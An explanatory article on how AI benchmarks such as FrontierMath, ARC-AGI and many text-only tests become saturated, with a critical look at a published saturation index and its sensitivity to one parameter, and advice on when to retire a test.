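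Astra's solution to the last unsolved problem is a better sign. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. There are similar signs outside the benchmark. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results that OpenAI announced for Astra on long-open problems in areas such as group theory and coding theory. OpenAI also reported that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart; the best earlier bound was 240. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with contributing substantially to the research (Epoch AI's *AI in math*).

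Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, when AI models had together solved every problem at least once. It had already published a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, for which Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems, all unsolved as of August 2026, from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem, Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none.

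This design prevents a model from reciting a known solution or guessing a number. It may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find an argument but fail to write it in Lean. Each problem also loses its protection against contamination once it is solved. By late October, people or AI had solved 17 of the 68 problems, so Epoch AI now has to compare the dates of those solutions with each new model's training cutoff.

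### ARC-AGI: three versions of one idea

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system learns something new. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that every task has a different rule and that solvers need only basic concepts such as objects, shapes and small numbers.

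Large language models did very badly on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-3 solved none of the tasks, and the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% with a program that tried combinations of simple operations on the grids. All the programs in that contest together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, so nearly half the test could be solved by brute-force search. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained the preview on most of the public practice tasks. The released version scored at most 53% in ARC Prize's tests the following April.

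ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but dropped tasks that brute-force search could solve and combined several rules in one task. It included only test tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. By September 2026 the best score was 95.0%, and five models scored between 89% and 95%. The test tasks were not public, so the models had become better at these puzzles. But developers had also learned what kind of puzzle to expect. In late 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, noticed that a Gemini model correctly named the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to numbers, although its instructions gave only the numbers. The model had probably seen many such tasks in training.

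ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small games. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal and the controls by trying things. The score depends on finishing levels and on how many actions the player uses compared with people. R&D World reported that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By September, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that GPT-6 Astra's result depended strongly on the harness.

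| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long sessions. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models under equal conditions. The higher figures are more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features.

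With those features, Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. This baseline excludes people who didn't finish. When ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, it means that at least one person solved each game. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only 2 of the 12 people who tried one of the games finished all its levels.

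Astra's notes are good evidence that it learned the games as it played. It wrote down rules and plans in its own shorthand and updated them as it met new obstacles. It is less clear how far this ability extends. Chollet had predicted in February 2026 that scores on ARC-AGI-3 would rise quickly if large companies targeted the test directly, as he said they had with ARC-AGI-2. Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 did not come with a similar gain on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Astra scored 61.2 on the index, and its predecessor scored 60.9. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but says that the test's games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world.

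### An index of saturation

These histories are single cases, and people remember them because the scores rose so fast. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for general patterns in 60 text-only benchmarks that developers and researchers use widely. They call a benchmark saturated if two conditions hold:

1. The scores of the best models are too close to tell apart statistically.
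2. Those scores are near the highest that the benchmark allows in practice.

If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. Five models stuck at 30% may all need the same breakthrough, after which the test could separate them again.

To measure saturation, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and estimate the uncertainty of each score s by its standard error:

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s)/n_eff), where n_eff = n^α

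Here n is the number of test items. With α = 1, this is the ordinary formula for an accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues use α = 0.5, which replaces n with its square root. They then divide the gap between the two scores by the standard error of that gap, which gives the normalised score range R, and turn R into an index S between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the uncertainty, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" when S is at least 0.7, "very high" when it is at least 0.9, "low" when it is below 0.3, and "very low" when it is below 0.01.

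By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference, and neither did requiring open-ended answers or building items from templates. Benchmarks with more items, and those that experts had put together, were less saturated than others of similar age.

### How much the label depends on α

Suppose the best model scores 90%, the fifth scores 87%, and the test has 1,000 items. The table shows the index for three values of α.

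| α | Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 45 points | 0.07 | 1.00 | Very high |
| 0.5 (the default) | 32 | 8.0 points | 0.37 | 0.87 | High |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 2.1 | 0.01 | Low |

The default α treats a test of 1,000 items as if it had 32. If all 1,000 are counted, the three-point gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors, so the first model is better than the fifth by the usual 95% criterion. Depending on α, the same scores can therefore indicate a saturated benchmark or one that still distinguishes the top models.

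Akhtar and colleagues chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and using the full count would have made nearly all the large ones look unsaturated. This is a reasonable way to keep a few huge tests from dominating the comparison, but it doesn't estimate how uncertain the scores are. When they tried α = 1, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) kept the same label. The order is therefore much more reliable than the headline count of 29.

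The choice also affects the finding about larger tests, because the number of items is part of the formula. With scores of 90% and 87% and the default α, S is 0.96 for 100 items and 0.64 for 10,000. Larger tests would get lower values of S even if the models' scores were equally close on all tests. The practical advice still holds, because more items make small differences easier to detect.

Finally, the index measures only the first condition, because its only ceiling is the best observed score. For example, in September 2026 the five models in OpenAI's comparison scored between 73.2% and 97.6% on 41 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, which gives S ≈ 0.18, or low saturation. The test could still rank the weaker models, but it had almost no room left to show further progress by the best one.

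### How strong are the conclusions?

The finding about private tests is based on only four benchmarks. If two of the four had been saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true saturation rate among private tests would have run from about 7% to 93%, which is compatible with either a large benefit or a large disadvantage from secrecy.

A benchmark can also saturate without being gamed. Even a private test that measures an ability perfectly will saturate once models have that ability. The main reason to keep questions secret is to make high scores believable, and the study did not measure whether secrecy does this. Tier 4's held-out problems did not delay saturation, but without them there would be much less reason to trust Astra's result.

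The same applies to open-ended answers and templates, which can make a test harder to game even if its scores later bunch at the top. Comparing templated benchmarks with others gave p = 0.10, but only 14 benchmarks were templated, so this is weak evidence that the two groups don't differ.

Older benchmarks appear more likely to be saturated, but the simple trend is not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Age and size had the most consistent effects in a regression that included all the properties at once. However, that regression fitted many properties to only 60 benchmarks, and size was partly built into the result.

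Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can't show what causes saturation. Nobody assigned benchmarks at random to be private or expert-written. Experts may, for example, write harder questions, in which case the difficulty of the questions, rather than the experts' care, would delay saturation. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to resist saturation until the study accounted for their being 16 months younger on average. The selection of benchmarks also favours tests that developers were already working to improve on, because those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them.

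The study names ARC-AGI among the expert-made benchmarks that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. But in OpenAI's comparison from September 2026, all five models with a reported result scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on the first version.

### When to retire a test

Saturation is a success when a test is valid and the best models have mastered what it measures. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish this from saturation in a test that has become too imprecise or too narrow to show the remaining differences between models. An evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which has happened. The best scores on MMLU are close to the limit set by its faulty questions, but many models had seen the test's questions. On Tier 4, held-out problems and new mathematical results support the conclusion that models can now do this kind of mathematics.

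The study recommends that designers:

- make the test large or hard enough that real differences between models exceed the noise, and report results for separate skills
- refresh the items regularly, for example by rotating hidden subsets
- publish confidence intervals and the spread of the top scores, not just the best score
- decide before launch when they will revise, expand or retire the test

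The last step begins when the best models become statistically indistinguishable, but Akhtar and colleagues set no numerical threshold for this. Because the label depends so much on α, a designer who adopts this rule should state in advance which models to compare and how to calculate the uncertainty. For a single benchmark, the ordinary standard error is a better basis for that calculation, and there is no reason to take the square root of the number of items. Ideally, the designer would calculate the standard error from the items on which two models differ, since both take the same test.

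A test may need to be retired before it saturates if its questions are faulty or have leaked, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. A saturated test can no longer distinguish between the top models, but it can still be an inexpensive way to check that a new or smaller model hasn't lost an ability.

Epoch AI keeps a collection of unsolved mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. When a person or a model solves one, Epoch AI removes that problem instead of retiring the whole test, because a later solution would not be a discovery (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*). The collection therefore has no percentage score for each model, and nobody can use it to draw a trend line.

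Replacing a test is harder than retiring it. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can build a meaningful new benchmark. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that designers must now give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks at which human experts still beat AI. SuperGLUE had all four when it replaced GLUE. ARC-AGI-3 uses games that take many moves instead of short puzzles, and the Erdős problems have no human solutions to compare with.
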